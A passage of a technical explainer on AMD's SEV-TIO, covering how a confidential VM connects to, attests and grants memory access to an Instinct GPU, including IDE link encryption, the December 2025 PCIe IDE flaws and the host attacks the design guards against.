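| TIO_DEV_STATUS | Reports the state of the connection | No |
| TIO_DEV_DISCONNECT | Ends the IDE streams and the session | Yes, unless forced |
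| TIO_DEV_RECLAIM | Releases the memory that held the record | No |

TIO_INIT takes no settings. It fails if the host did not set TIO_EN earlier, and its effect lasts until the host shuts down SEV-SNP, including in the IOMMUs.

The host uses TIO_DEV_CREATE to donate memory for the device context, the firmware's record of the GPU. TIO_STATUS gives the required size. The pages need not be contiguous, but the ASP does not translate addresses, so the host must give it a list of the pages' physical addresses. The host first gives up control of the pages in the RMP. The firmware then marks them as a device context, and from that point the RMP prevents host software from altering them.

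The host also supplies the GPU's routing ID, PCIe segment and root port number in this command. For example, if the GPU's function 0 is device 0 on bus 0x41, the routing ID is 0x4100. The firmware sends nothing to the GPU at this stage, so the command can succeed even for a device that has no security features.

TIO_DEV_CONNECT is the first real test of the GPU. The host passes the device context, the traffic classes to protect and a stream number for each class. It also chooses a certificate slot, because an SPDM device can hold several certificate chains, for example one from the maker and one from the owner. The firmware then works through the connection:

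1. The ASP and the GPU exchange their capabilities and agree on algorithms. In this exchange the ASP declares the longest time it may need for a cryptographic step. It gives the maximum that PCIe allows, 2²³ microseconds or about 8.4 seconds.
2. The ASP fetches the certificate chain from the chosen slot.
3. The two sides carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each combines its own secret with a public value from the other and both arrive at the same key. The GPU signs the exchange with the private key that belongs to its certificate.
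4. Inside the encrypted session, the ASP and the GPU negotiate the keys for the IDE streams.
5. The ASP checks that the GPU supports TDISP.

If any step fails, the firmware returns the device context to its earlier state, and the host can try again. If every step succeeds, the host receives the certificate chain, and the ASP stores a SHA-384 digest of it in the device context. A guest can later check the chain it gets from the host against that digest.

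The operator can confirm the outcome with TIO_DEV_STATUS, which shows whether the device is connected, is not connected, needs to resynchronise or has an error. It also lists the algorithms and stream numbers in use. Before ending the connection, the host must take back any part of the GPU that a guest is using. TIO_DEV_DISCONNECT then clears the IDE keys from the processor's side of the link and closes the session. A force option does the same without waiting for a GPU that has stopped responding.

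AMD's first kernel patches for SEV-TIO made up the first of four planned phases and covered only link encryption on the host (Kardashevskiy, 2025, *PCI/TSM*).

### Messages the host carries but cannot forge

The ASP has no connection of its own to the GPU's mailbox, so the host has to carry every SPDM message between the two. AMD designed the transport so that the host does not need to know which commands produce messages or what the messages mean:

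1. The host sends the ASP a command such as TIO_DEV_CONNECT, together with the addresses of four buffers.
2. The ASP writes an SPDM request into the request buffer and returns the status SPDM_REQUEST.
3. The host copies the request into the GPU's mailbox and waits for the answer.
4. The host puts the answer into the response buffer and sends the same command again.
5. The ASP processes the answer. If it needs to send another request, it returns SPDM_REQUEST again, and the cycle repeats until it returns a different status.

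Of the other two buffers, one holds data the ASP saves between rounds and the other holds any output for the host, such as the certificate chain. The RMP prevents the host from changing the saved data while a command is in progress. The response buffer has no such protection and can be in any kind of page. The ASP has to treat the buffer's contents as untrusted anyway, since they come from the host.

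Each request has a label that indicates to the host whether it belongs to the encrypted session, because the mailbox requires each message's type to be specified. Each GPU can have only one exchange in progress, but the host can interleave exchanges with different GPUs, so it could connect all the GPUs on an eight-GPU server at once.

The opening messages are not encrypted, so the host can read and alter them, for instance by removing the stronger algorithms from the GPU's list. But the GPU's signature covers a digest of the messages exchanged so far, so the ASP would detect that its copy of the messages differed from the GPU's. The host can also see both public values of the Diffie–Hellman exchange, but cannot calculate the shared key from them.

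Once the session has begun, encryption hides the content of the messages, and an authentication tag on each one reveals any changes. Message counters prevent the host from passing off an old message as a new one. The host can still delay, drop or corrupt a message, but this only makes the command stall or fail. That gives the host no additional power, because it can always refuse to run a guest.

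This protection depends on validating the certificate chain, but AMD states that the ASP firmware does not do this and uses the key in the chain's last certificate "as if it is trustworthy". A hostile host could therefore answer the ASP's messages itself, using a certificate it had just created. The connection would succeed, and the host would have the session keys and the IDE keys.

The guest has to detect this deception by checking the certificate chain, which would not lead back to a manufacturer it trusts. The host cannot get past this check by copying a real GPU's certificate, because it lacks the private key needed to sign the exchange. A guest that skips the check has no assurance about the session or the encrypted link, even if the ASP reports both as working.

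### What an IDE stream protects

PCIe defines two kinds of IDE stream. A link stream covers the connection between two neighbouring ports, so a switch on the route decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again. SEV-TIO uses selective streams. Only the GPU and the root port have the keys to these, so switches forward the traffic without decrypting it.

The GPU gets its keys through the SPDM session. On the processor side, the ASP has a private path to the root complex, the part of the chip that contains the root ports. In *SEV TIO*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, Kardashevskiy (2024) drew this path as a side channel that bypasses the host.

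Link encryption covers a packet's payload but leaves much of the header readable, because switches need it to route the packet. AMD's statement that attackers along the route, such as a malicious switch, see only ciphertext therefore applies only to the payload. The readable header shows the type of request, its length, the devices involved and, for reads and writes, the memory address. The PCIe standard has an option to encrypt part of the header as well.

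Encryption also doesn't hide when packets travel or how many there are. An observer could recognise a large transfer at startup as a model loading and estimate the model's size from the volume. During use, bursts of traffic could show when requests arrive and roughly how much data goes back. A tenant who needs to hide these patterns would have to add dummy traffic or send data at a constant rate, because SEV-TIO does neither.

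IDE protects only the route between the chips. Inside them, the RMP and the GPU's own isolation have to protect the data.

### The cost in bandwidth

IDE adds bytes to every packet. In the PCIe standard, a 4-byte prefix identifies the stream, and a 12-byte integrity tag follows the payload. A block of weights therefore has more overhead when it is sent in smaller packets.

Suppose a GPU on a PCIe 5.0 link reads weights from the guest's memory, and the processor returns them in packets with 256 bytes of payload each:

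| Part of the packet | Bytes without IDE | Bytes with IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker and sequence number | 4 | 4 |
| IDE prefix | 0 | 4 |
| Header | 12 | 12 |
| Payload | 256 | 256 |
| Integrity tag | 0 | 12 |
| Link checksum | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 276 | 292 |

The extra 16 bytes make up 5.5% of the larger packet, so a full link delivers 5.5% less data per second. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries about 63 gigabytes per second in each direction before packet overhead. That leaves about 58.4 gigabytes per second of payload without IDE and 55.2 with it. Loading 140 gigabytes of weights would take at least 2.5 seconds instead of 2.4.

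The calculation leaves out acknowledgements and any delay in the encryption engines. The overhead is proportionally higher for smaller packets. With a 64-byte payload, the same 16 bytes are 16% of the packet. The standard lets a sender reduce this overhead by covering several packets with one tag. For large transfers, the loss is modest, and the guest no longer has to copy every byte through a bounce buffer.

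### The IDE flaws of December 2025

Four Intel employees found three flaws in the IDE standard itself, and Intel, AMD and the CERT Coordination Center published notices about them on 9 December 2025. The flaws let an attacker make a receiver accept genuine encrypted packets in the wrong order or context, but they don't reveal the keys.

According to AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025), CVE-2025-9612 stems from insufficient guidance in the PCIe standard and may let an attacker replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection. Intel (2025) calls the flaw Forbidden IDE Reordering. PCIe lets some packets overtake others but forbids it where the order matters. For example, a GPU might write a result to the guest's memory and then answer a query with "finished". If the answer overtakes the result, the guest reads the old contents of memory and treats them as the GPU's output.

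CVE-2025-9613, Completion Timeout Redirection, involves the tags that match answers to requests, which are unrelated to the integrity tags. When a device reads from memory, it labels its request with a short tag, and the answer carries the same tag. If the answer is too slow, the request times out and the device may reuse the tag for a new request. The old answer can then arrive and be mistaken for the answer to the new request. According to AMD, this may send data to the wrong security context.

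CVE-2025-9614, Delayed Posted Redirection, arises when a device is reassigned while a write from its previous user is still in transit. If the two ends of the stream neither flush it nor change its keys, the receiver may process the old write in the new user's context. This is directly relevant to cloud operators that reassign a GPU from one tenant to another.

All three have a severity score of 1.8 out of 10. SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities* attributes the low rating to the physical or low-level access that an attack requires. This is reasonable for an ordinary server, where someone with such access could do worse things more easily, but a confidential VM is supposed to withstand an operator who has that access. Intel describes the attacker as privileged system software, which in SEV-SNP's threat model is the hypervisor. The attacks are still difficult,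 but they matter more to a tenant than the score implies.

It is not fully clear which AMD products the flaws affect. AMD writes in its notice that the EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 "may be impacted" and that it expects more details from PCI-SIG, the body that maintains the PCIe standard. The CERT Coordination Center lists AMD as affected by all three flaws, based on a statement from 24 November 2025. It lists vendors rather than individual products, so the listing does not show whether any Instinct GPU is affected. AMD names only CPUs, although a GPU with IDE has to implement the other end of the same protocol.

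Intel traces the flaws to IDE implementations under revision 5 or higher of the PCIe specification, which would include any IDE support on the MI350 series' PCIe 5.0 links.

PCI-SIG has drafted a correction, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" (TLPs, or transaction layer packets, are the packets that IDE encrypts). It will become part of revisions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, and makers can also apply it to PCIe 5.0 products. The CERT Coordination Center expects the corrections to reach users as firmware and hardware updates. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) already lists a patch as available, but for the specification, not for a processor.

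Intel published guidance for each flaw along with its notice. For CVE-2025-9614, it recommended the first production release of TDX Connect, Intel's counterpart to SEV-TIO. AMD's notice offered no fix or workaround, and AMD had not revised it by June 2026. CERT/CC's machine-readable record still listed AMD as affected on 1 December 2026, but the record had not changed since its publication a year earlier.

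An operator with an EPYC 9005 should therefore ask AMD and the server's maker which firmware version, if any, contains the correction, and ask the same about the GPU. Testing from inside a guest is unlikely to show whether the correction is present, because IDE works below the level that operating systems can observe. In the meantime, the operator can reduce the risk from CVE-2025-9614 by disconnecting and reconnecting the GPU between tenants, which replaces the IDE keys. This takes time and interrupts every other guest on the same GPU. It also does not protect a tenant against a hostile operator, who could skip the step.

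## Binding a GPU to a guest and checking what it is

After TIO_DEV_CONNECT, the ASP has a protected session with the GPU, but no guest can use the GPU yet. The host must choose a guest, map the GPU's registers into that guest's address space, and have the ASP lock the GPU's settings. The guest can then examine evidence about the GPU and decide whether to trust it.

### From host control to one guest

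The host begins with TIO_TDI_CREATE. It donates memory, which the firmware turns into a record of one TDI. Host software cannot alter this record. The host identifies the TDI by a 12-byte interface ID, whose format comes from the TDISP standard. An operator assigning four virtual functions of one GPU to four guests would create four of these records under the same device record. The firmware will not create a second record for the same TDI. At this stage, the firmware sends nothing to the GPU.

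Next, the host maps the TDI's MMIO pages into the guest's private address space and puts their RMP entries into the Pre-Guest state. The entries list the guest as owner, but their Validated bits are clear, so the guest cannot use the registers yet. An Immutable bit in each entry stops the hypervisor from changing the entry with RMPUPDATE.

The host then sends TIO_TDI_BIND, which links the TDI to the guest, and includes a 16-bit guest device ID of its choosing. The guest uses this ID to refer to the TDI in its messages to the ASP, so two TDIs in the same guest cannot share one. The ID is only a label, and the guest cannot use it to verify anything about the GPU. When the host forwards one of these messages, it must supply the matching TDI record. According to AMD, the ASP sends the guest an error if the record is wrong, which prevents the host from answering a request about one GPU with information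 about another.

### What each TDISP state allows

Binding moves the TDI through the TDISP states. AMD describes them as follows in its white paper:

| State | What the host may change | What the TDI may do | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Anything | Work for the host or an ordinary guest, without access to private memory | To Locked, when the ASP requests a lock |
| Locked | Nothing that affects the security of the guest's data | Report its configuration, but not perform DMA | To Run, when the ASP requests it; to Unlocked, when the ASP requests it; to Error, when the GPU detects a fault or forbidden change |
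| Run | Nothing that affects the security of the guest's data | Accept register accesses and perform DMA | To Unlocked, when the ASP requests it; to Error, when the GPU detects a fault or forbidden change |
| Error | Nothing that would restore access to the guest's data | Block further access to private memory | To Unlocked, when the ASP requests recovery |

The host starts the commands that produce these requests but cannot forge the requests. Only the GPU can move a TDI to the Error state.

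A VM without SEV-SNP support can use an unlocked TDI. An operator can therefore rent the same GPU to ordinary customers and confidential-computing customers at different times.

The firmware specification calls the first two states CONFIG_UNLOCKED and CONFIG_LOCKED. When the host binds an unlocked TDI, the TDI stops at Locked if the command's STATE_TRANSITION bit is 0, or continues through Locked to Run if the bit is 1. AMD explains that stopping at Locked lets the host supply further configuration to the TDI. The host can later send the command again with the bit set to 1 to move the TDI to Run.

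AMD's text is inconsistent about this second command. According to one table, a locked TDI moves to Run even if the bit is 0, but according to the text below the table, this is an error. The text also mentions a move from Run back to Locked, which is in neither the table nor the 2023 state diagram. The firmware must reject the command with IN_USE if the TDI is already bound, and AMD states no exception for a TDI that an earlier bind command left in Locked. Read literally, this rule would block the two-step route. A driver developer should set the bit to 1 for the second step and test whether the firmware accepts the command.

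### Options in the bind command

The host sets four further options when it binds a TDI. The ASP passes them to the GPU in the request that locks it.

| Option | Permitted value | Effect when set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| NO_FW_UPDATE | 0 or 1 | The GPU rejects firmware updates while the TDI is locked |
| LOCK_MSIX | 0 or 1 | The GPU freezes the table that determines where its interrupts go |
| BIND_P2P | 0 only | The TDI may exchange data directly with other devices |
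| ALL_REQUEST_REDIRECT | 1 only | DMA requests with already translated addresses must still pass through the root complex |

The last option, ALL_REQUEST_REDIRECT, concerns devices that cache address translations. Such a device can ask the IOMMU for a physical address once and use it in later requests. A PCIe switch might then forward a request straight to another device, bypassing the processor's checks. ALL_REQUEST_REDIRECT forces the request to go through the processor first. The ban on BIND_P2P prevents direct transfers between devices for the same reason, but it slows transfers between GPUs connected only by PCIe.

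An untrusted host chooses the two options that are not fixed, but it cannot hide its choice because the ASP sends all four values to the guest in a protected response. The guest can refuse the GPU if any value is unacceptable. A guest should require NO_FW_UPDATE, because otherwise the host could replace the firmware after the guest has checked it.

### Checking before or after Run

In AMD's white paper, the guest examines the TDI while it is in the Locked state, and the ASP moves the TDI to Run only after the guest accepts it as trustworthy. Revision 0.91 of the firmware specification also allows a different order that can be just as safe, in which a single bind command takes the TDI to Run and the guest makes its checks afterwards.

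Run freezes the same settings as Locked, so the host still cannot change them. Even in Run, the IOMMU blocks the TDI from private memory, as it would any untrusted device, until the ASP writes the TDI's SDTE at the guest's request. The guest also cannot send anything to the TDI's private registers until the ASP validates their pages, again at the guest's request.

Only the GPU enforces the wait in Locked, so the guest can't rely on it to stop a counterfeit GPU from sending DMA requests. Until the guest has authenticated the GPU, it can rely only on the barriers in its own processor, which it needs in both orders. The older order does add a second barrier if the GPU is genuine but has a fault that makes it misbehave in Run.

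The newer order is unsafe if the guest opens its memory to the GPU before it finishes checking the device. The ASP cannot prevent this because it has no information about what the guest has checked.

AMD's Linux developers were still undecided in 2024 about who should start these transitions. In his slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference, Kardashevskiy put question marks beside a lock and run started by the guest. In his guest driver patch from February 2026, the guest starts both. It asks the hypervisor to bind the TDI and leave it in the Locked state, then fetches the interface report. The guest requests Run only when its administrator accepts the device. This order is close to the one in the 2023 white paper.

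### Three pieces of evidence

The guest has three objects to examine, and each answers a different question:

| Evidence | What it establishes | How the host obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Who made the GPU, and which individual GPU it is | TIO_DEV_CONNECT or TIO_DEV_CERTIFICATES |
| Device measurements | Which firmware and settings the GPU has | TIO_DEV_MEASUREMENTS |
| Interface report | How the host configured this TDI | TIO_TDI_BIND or TIO_TDI_REPORT |

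A certificate chain begins with a root certificate, which the guest must already trust. Each certificate's key signs the next certificate, and the last one certifies the GPU's own key, which the GPU used to sign the exchange that opened its session with the ASP. If the chain is valid, the ASP's session is with a device that the maker certified. The guest can validate the chain itself or, as AMD suggests, leave this to a remote party with the authority to approve devices.

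The measurements are a series of numbered blocks. SPDM defines their general format, and the GPU's maker decides what goes into each one. Besides firmware digests, the blocks may contain lists of settings that affect security. The ASP requests every block the GPU offers, and the host chooses whether to request them as digests or in raw form, so a verifier must handle whichever form it receives.

The interface report covers only the TDI. It lists the TDI's register and memory ranges, with attributes such as whether untrusted software may access a range. Without the report, the guest would know these addresses only from the configuration space that the host emulates. Suppose a virtual function has one range for commands and another that gives access to the GPU's memory. If the host swapped the two, the guest's driver could write a prompt into the command registers. The report lets the guest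 detect ranges in the wrong order, gaps between them, or pages that belong to another device.

### How the guest detects tampering

The ASP does not send these objects to the guest directly. The host gets them from the ASP and passes them on, and AMD leaves the method to software developers. The ASP keeps a SHA-384 digest of each object and gives the digests to the guest over their protected channel. In the patch, Kardashevskiy combines the two deliveries in one exchange. With a complete set of evidence, it would work like this:

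1. The guest reserves some shared pages, 32 kilobytes at first, and sends the ASP an encrypted request called TIO_MSG_TDI_INFO_REQ.
2. The host forwards the request and writes the evidence into the shared pages.
3. The ASP returns an encrypted answer with the three digests, the bind options and the algorithms that protect the SPDM session.
4. The guest copies the evidence into private memory, calculates the digests and compares them with those from the ASP.

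The guest has to copy the evidence out of the shared pages before it calculates anything, because the host can still write to those pages. Otherwise the host could leave genuine measurements in place during the comparison and replace them with false ones afterwards.

Suppose the GPU is running old firmware with a known flaw, and the host replaces the GPU's measurements with those of a fully updated one. The ASP's digest comes from the measurements it received itself, so the guest finds that the digest does not match the measurements from the host. The host cannot alter the digest because it does not have the key to the channel.

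A match proves only that the guest received what the ASP received. The guest still has to validate the certificate chain, because the ASP does not.

The ASP also does not request signed measurements from the GPU, because AMD reasons that the encrypted session already shows where they came from. This is enough for the guest, which can get the digest from the ASP, but a remote server that receives only the measurements has no signature to check.

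Kardashevskiy's patch does not yet carry out the whole procedure. It defines labels for all three objects but requests only the interface report, and it stores the ASP's digest of that report without comparing the two. In the cover letter for the series, Kardashevskiy leaves certificates and measurements to the last of four planned phases. Developers for Arm processors also take evidence from the host and digests from trusted firmware. *coco/TSM* (K.V, 2026), a patch series from April, includes the comparison between report and digest and enables DMA only after it succeeds.

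### A genuine measurement that is out of date

The host may also show the guest a measurement that was once correct. Suppose the GPU has a firmware setting that turns on a debugging interface, through which the host could read a guest's data:

1. The host connects the ASP to the GPU and requests measurements while debugging is off. The ASP stores their digest.
2. The host turns debugging on. The TDI is still unlocked, so the GPU permits the change.
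3. The host binds the TDI. The lock now freezes the settings with debugging on.
4. The host gives the guest the measurements from step 1.

The digests match, because these are the last measurements the ASP retrieved. The ASP's answer also includes a flag, MEAS_DIGEST_FRESH, which is 1 only if the ASP retrieved the measurements after the TDI was locked and bound. Here the flag is 0, so the guest should ask the host for new measurements. These will show that debugging is on, provided the GPU measures that setting. If the host refuses, the guest should reject the GPU.

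A fresh measurement can also go out of date, and NO_FW_UPDATE is meant to prevent this. According to AMD, a guest that finds both flags set can conclude that the measurements will not change while the TDI remains bound. The restriction applies to the entire GPU, so if one of eight tenants has a TDI with this option, the operator cannot update the firmware until that tenant releases the TDI or the operator reclaims it.

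The guests on one GPU also share its measurement digest, because the ASP keeps the digest in the device record. If the host requests new measurements for a second guest, the first guest's copy may no longer match. This can happen without an attack, so guest software should fetch the evidence again before it raises an alarm.

The host can also supply a 256-bit random number, or nonce, when it requests measurements, and AMD states that the digest covers the nonce. A guest could choose the nonce and ask the host to use it, which would prove that the measurement came after the guest's request. However, AMD does not define a way for the guest to pass the nonce to the host.

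### Swapping the GPU after the check

A host might wait until the guest has approved a TDI, then unbind it, change its settings and bind it again under the same guest device ID. The guest would then give the TDI access to its memory under a configuration it had not checked.

AMD prevents this by requiring the guest to send TIO_MSG_TDI_INFO_REQ before it requests an SDTE write from the ASP. For the rule to work, the firmware must clear its record of any earlier request when the host rebinds the TDI. The guest's attempt to open its memory to the TDI then fails, and it has to request the digests again. It must also compare them again, because repeating the request alone would satisfy the rule without detecting the change.

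The ASP's answer also contains a count of the interface reports it has retrieved for the TDI. Unbinding resets the count to 0 and a new binding sets it to 1, so the count can be the same before and after a swap. A guest should not use the count alone to detect a swap.

AMD lists no error code for a guest that skipped the request. In the February patch, the guest doesn't check the status in the ASP's response to the SDTE request anyway, so it could continue as if it had opened its memory when the ASP had refused. The GPU would then fail to work, but no data would leak.

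### What a verifier needs for an Instinct GPU

Intact and current evidence still has to be judged. The guest, or a server acting for the tenant, needs three things to do so:

- a root certificate from AMD, obtained through a channel that the host does not control
- reference measurements, which give the expected values for each approved firmware version and explain what each block means
- a revocation route, so that it can reject a GPU whose key has leaked or a certificate that AMD has withdrawn

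AMD publishes a specification for its processor certificates that describes the root certificate, the chain below it, and how to download the certificates and a revocation list. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that AMD's key service issues a certificate for each combination of physical processor and firmware versions. A verifier can thus use public sources to establish whether a guest report came from a genuine EPYC processor.

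AMD does not appear to have published equivalents for Instinct GPUs. AMD (2025) advertises DICE attestation in its MI350X brochure, and AMD also advertises it in its sales document for the MI350P, but the attestation is of little help to a verifier that has no root certificate to check the chain against.

| Requirement | EPYC processor | Instinct GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Published | No public version known |
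| Values for judging firmware | Versions in the guest report and certificate | No public reference measurements known |
| Revocation list | Published | No public version known |
| Link to the guest report | Not needed | Specified in SEV-TIO, on the processor's side |

AMD may supply the missing items to server makers or large customers under a confidentiality agreement. A tenant should ask for these items before renting a GPU for its attestation features.

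AMD has gone further for the Alveo MA35D, a video-processing card. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* explains how to obtain the card's measurements and compare them with a signed reference file. The file uses CoRIM, a standard format for reference measurements, and identifies each value by its SPDM block number. The format would also allow AMD to issue such files for Instinct GPUs.

NVIDIA's documentation for its ConnectX-8 network card shows the level of detail a verifier needs. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes where each certificate comes from. Three are part of the device image, a fourth goes into write-protected memory at the factory, and the card generates the rest when it starts. *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has a table that explains each measurement block and shows which blocks have a reference value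 in NVIDIA's CoRIM files. Block 1, for example, is a four-byte firmware version, with the major version in the highest byte.

Without these explanations, a tenant can see that two Instinct GPUs have different measurements but can't tell whether the difference matters. For example, one might have newer firmware, and the other might have debugging enabled.

An organisation that owns its servers could also issue its own identity certificate for the GPU's key. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, describes how parties other than the maker can do this. The owner would put the certificate in one of the GPU's certificate slots, if the GPU allows this, and the host would select that slot when connecting. The certificate stops working if the inputs from which the GPU derives the key change. With DICE, a firmware update may change them.

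The owner could also record the certificate chain and measurements of a GPU it has inspected, and later accept only those values. This would detect a substitution or a changed setting, but would not prove that the GPU was genuine at the start. Neither option helps much in a public cloud, where the owner is the operator, which the tenant does not want to trust.

### Linking the GPU to the guest report

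A remote server that holds the key to a model's weights must verify that the GPU evidence and the guest report concern the same VM. Otherwise, a malicious host could pair a report from a trustworthy VM with evidence from a GPU in another machine.

The ASP can make this link itself. When the host sends the command TIO_TDI_DIGEST_REPORT, the ASP produces a signed statement containing digests of the GPU's certificate, measurements and interface report, along with REPORT_ID, a number that also appears in the guest report. If REPORT_ID is the same in both and both signatures are valid, the server has verified that the ASP bound this TDI to this guest.

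The ASP signs the statement with either the VCEK or the VLEK, the same two keys that can sign guest reports. The VCEK belongs to an individual chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key Certificate Definition* defines the VLEK, which is loaded onto the processor and has its own certificate chain. AMD contradicts itself about which key the ASP uses by default, so the host should select one explicitly. The signed statement covers a digest of the GPU's last certificate, whereas the digest in the guest's protected answer covers the GPU's whole certificate chain.

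The signed statement contains neither a nonce nor the freshness flag, so a host could obtain a statement while the GPU was in a sound state, rebind the GPU with different settings, and continue to show the old statement. The signature and REPORT_ID would still be correct.

The guest can avoid this by making the link in its own report, using the 512 bits that it can fill freely. The Linux kernel documentation advises including a nonce there to prevent replays. The tenant's key server would then add the GPU to its check of the VM:

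1. The server sends the guest a nonce.
2. The guest compares the three digests and checks the freshness flag and bind options.
3. The guest hashes the nonce, its public key and the GPU evidence together. It puts the result in the free bits and requests a guest report.
4. The guest sends the report and all the GPU evidence to the server.
5. The server verifies the report and recalculates the hash. It then checks the GPU's certificate chain, revocation status and measurements.
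6. If everything passes, the server releases the decryption key for the weights to the guest.

The server relies on the guest's software to perform step 2 correctly. The server can rely on that software only if the report's digest of the guest's starting memory covers it, directly or through a further chain of checks. If the host rebinds the GPU later, the guest must repeat the comparison, because the guest already has the weights by then.

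A server that has only AMD's public material cannot finish step 5 for an Instinct GPU, because it cannot verify that the device behind the digests is a genuine Instinct GPU. It can verify that a genuine EPYC processor attests to the digests.

Developers are also still working out a common format for step 4. The programme for the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Confidential Computing MC* (2025) included a session by Mathieu Poirier and Thomas Fossati on moving toward a standard attestation token for assigned devices. *PCI device authentication & encryption* (Kardashevskiy and Poirier, 2025), presented at the same event, reopened the question of how the kernel should deliver device evidence to the programs that check it.

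## Opening private memory to the GPU and recovering from faults

After a guest accepts the GPU's evidence, it must still ask the ASP to validate the GPU's register pages, so that the guest's processor cores can reach the GPU, and to write the SDTE, so that the GPU can reach the guest's private memory.

### Validating the GPU's registers

A guest normally sets a page's Validated bit with the PVALIDATE instruction. On a device page, PVALIDATE raises a general protection exception, so the guest sends the ASP a TIO_MSG_MMIO_VALIDATE_REQ message instead. The message contains the MMIO range's number in the interface report, its starting guest address, and the number of 4-kilobyte pages to validate.

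According to AMD, the ASP changes the RMP only if the request passes these checks:

- The host has bound the TDI to this guest.
- The range appears in the interface report, at the offset the guest gave.
- Every page belongs to the guest, is a device page and has its Immutable bit set.
- The Validated bits of all the pages have the same value, unless the guest sets a flag to override this check.

These checks stop a host from putting ordinary memory or another device's registers where the guest expects the GPU. The ASP also links the pages to the TDI in hardware, so the guest's reads and writes travel in the right IDE stream.

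The interface report may mark some ranges as open to untrusted software. A guest can change this attribute with another message, TIO_MSG_MMIO_CONFIG_REQ, if the GPU allows it. The guest should do so for any range that carries commands or data.

The Linux guest driver from Kardashevskiy (2026), located in *coco/sev-guest*, processes the protected ranges one at a time, skipping those that contain interrupt tables because it does not support them yet. If the ASP refuses to validate a range, the driver logs an error, moves on to the next one and can still report success at the end. A production driver should reject the GPU instead.

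### Page counts for a 256 GB window

Besides its registers, a GPU can expose its own memory to the processor through a window of addresses. Suppose the window is 256 gigabytes, or 2³⁸ bytes:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB pages | 2³⁸ ÷ 2¹² | 67,108,864 |
| 2 MB pages | 2³⁸ ÷ 2²¹ | 131,072 |
| RMP space, at 16 bytes per 4 KB page | 2²⁶ × 16 bytes | 1 GB |

The 16-byte entry size comes from *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*. The window needs RMP space in addition to the space for system memory, so eight such GPUs would add 8 gigabytes to the RMP. Larger pages would not shrink the table, because it has an entry for every 4 kilobytes regardless of page size.

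The ASP accepts only 4-kilobyte pages here and returns status 10 if the request contains a page of any other size. The host therefore has to prepare all 67 million entries, and the ASP has to check and update them, which takes longer than it would with larger pages. AMD gives no timings, but if each entry took a tenth of a microsecond, the ASP's part alone would take nearly 7 seconds.

The guest can avoid most of this work by validating only part of the window. Its driver needs the command registers, but it can move bulk data by DMA and leave most of the GPU's memory unmapped.

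AMD's specification does not give the unit of the 32-bit offset field that a driver uses to validate a window in pieces. The field can reach offsets up to 4 gigabytes if the unit is bytes, or 16 terabytes if it is pages. Kardashevskiy's code always sends an offset of 0. It also treats a range's position as a number of pages when it checks the size but as a number of bytes when it calculates the address, so a range that starts partway through a window would get the wrong address.

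The 256-gigabyte window size is an assumption, because AMD's firmware specification does not give window sizes for individual GPUs. An administrator can find the real size with the Linux command `lspci -v`, which lists a device's address ranges. PCIe window sizes are powers of two, so an MI350X would need a 512-gigabyte window to expose all 288 gigabytes of its memory, which would double the results in the table. A virtual function with a share of the memory could have a smaller window.

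### What the SDTE contains

The SDTE is 64 bytes long. The guest sends a proposed entry in the message TIO_MSG_SDTE_WRITE_REQ, and the ASP copies the fields that the guest controls. In revision 0.91 of the specification, these are:

| Field | Meaning | Value in the Linux patch |
|---|---|---|
| V | The TDI may access the guest's private memory | 1 |
| IR | The TDI may read | 1 |
| IW | The TDI may write | 1 |
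| VMPL | Privilege level that applies to the TDI's accesses | 0 |
| VTOM_EN | Turns on the virtual top of memory | 1 |
| VIRTUAL_TOM | Address that separates private from shared accesses | 0x7fffffff |

SEV-SNP divides a guest into four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), with 0 the most privileged. The RMP records what each level may do with a page. At VMPL 0, the GPU has the same rights as the most privileged software in the guest.

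The ASP accepts SEV-TIO messages only if the guest encrypts them with VMPCK0, the message key for level 0. Some guests keep a small security module at that level and run Linux below it. Linux in such a guest would need the module to send the messages.

The virtual top of memory (vTOM) is a boundary in the guest's address space. The IOMMU treats a device's accesses below it as private, as if the C-bit were 1, and accesses at or above it as shared. The vTOM field is in units of 2 megabytes, and the value in the Linux patch puts the boundary 2 megabytes below 4 petabytes. No guest has that much memory, so in practice the IOMMU treats all of the GPU's accesses as private.

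### One DMA request from start to finish

Suppose the GPU reads a block of weights that is 5 gigabytes into the guest's address space, and the host has placed that page 141 gigabytes into the server's physical memory:

1. The GPU sends a read request for the 5-gigabyte address over the encrypted link, with its requester ID. The root port decrypts the request and checks that nobody has altered it.
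2. The IOMMU uses the requester ID to find the SDTE. V and IR are both 1, so the read may proceed. The entry also supplies the guest's ASID and the privilege level.
3. The address is below vTOM, so the IOMMU treats the access as private.
4. The IOMMU finds the host's page tables through the ordinary device table, which the host controls. They translate the address to 141 gigabytes.
5. The IOMMU looks up the RMP entry for that physical page. The entry must name this guest as the owner and 5 gigabytes as the guest address. Its Validated bit must be set, and level 0 must have permission to read.
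6. The memory controller decrypts the data with the guest's key, and the root port returns it to the GPU in the IDE stream.

The hypervisor could tamper with step 4, for example by mapping the address to a different page of the same guest. The RMP entry for that page records a different guest address, so step 5 would fail. The GPU would lose its connection to the guest, but it would not compute on the wrong data.

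A hostile host also cannot avoid these checks by switching off the IOMMU. The register fields that enable the IOMMU and locate the device table become read-only once SEV-SNP is running (AMD, 2025, *AMD I/O Virtualization Technology (IOMMU) Specification*).

Devices that cache address translations need an extra safeguard, because the IOMMU normally does not validate a cached physical address when the device uses it. A faulty GPU could therefore send an arbitrary address and reach any memory in the server. With secure ATS (address translation services), the device receives only a guest address, and the IOMMU translates it again on every access. The SDTE layout in Kardashevskiy's patch has a `sats` bit that appears to control this feature, but the patch leaves it at 0.

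### The GPU gets all of private memory

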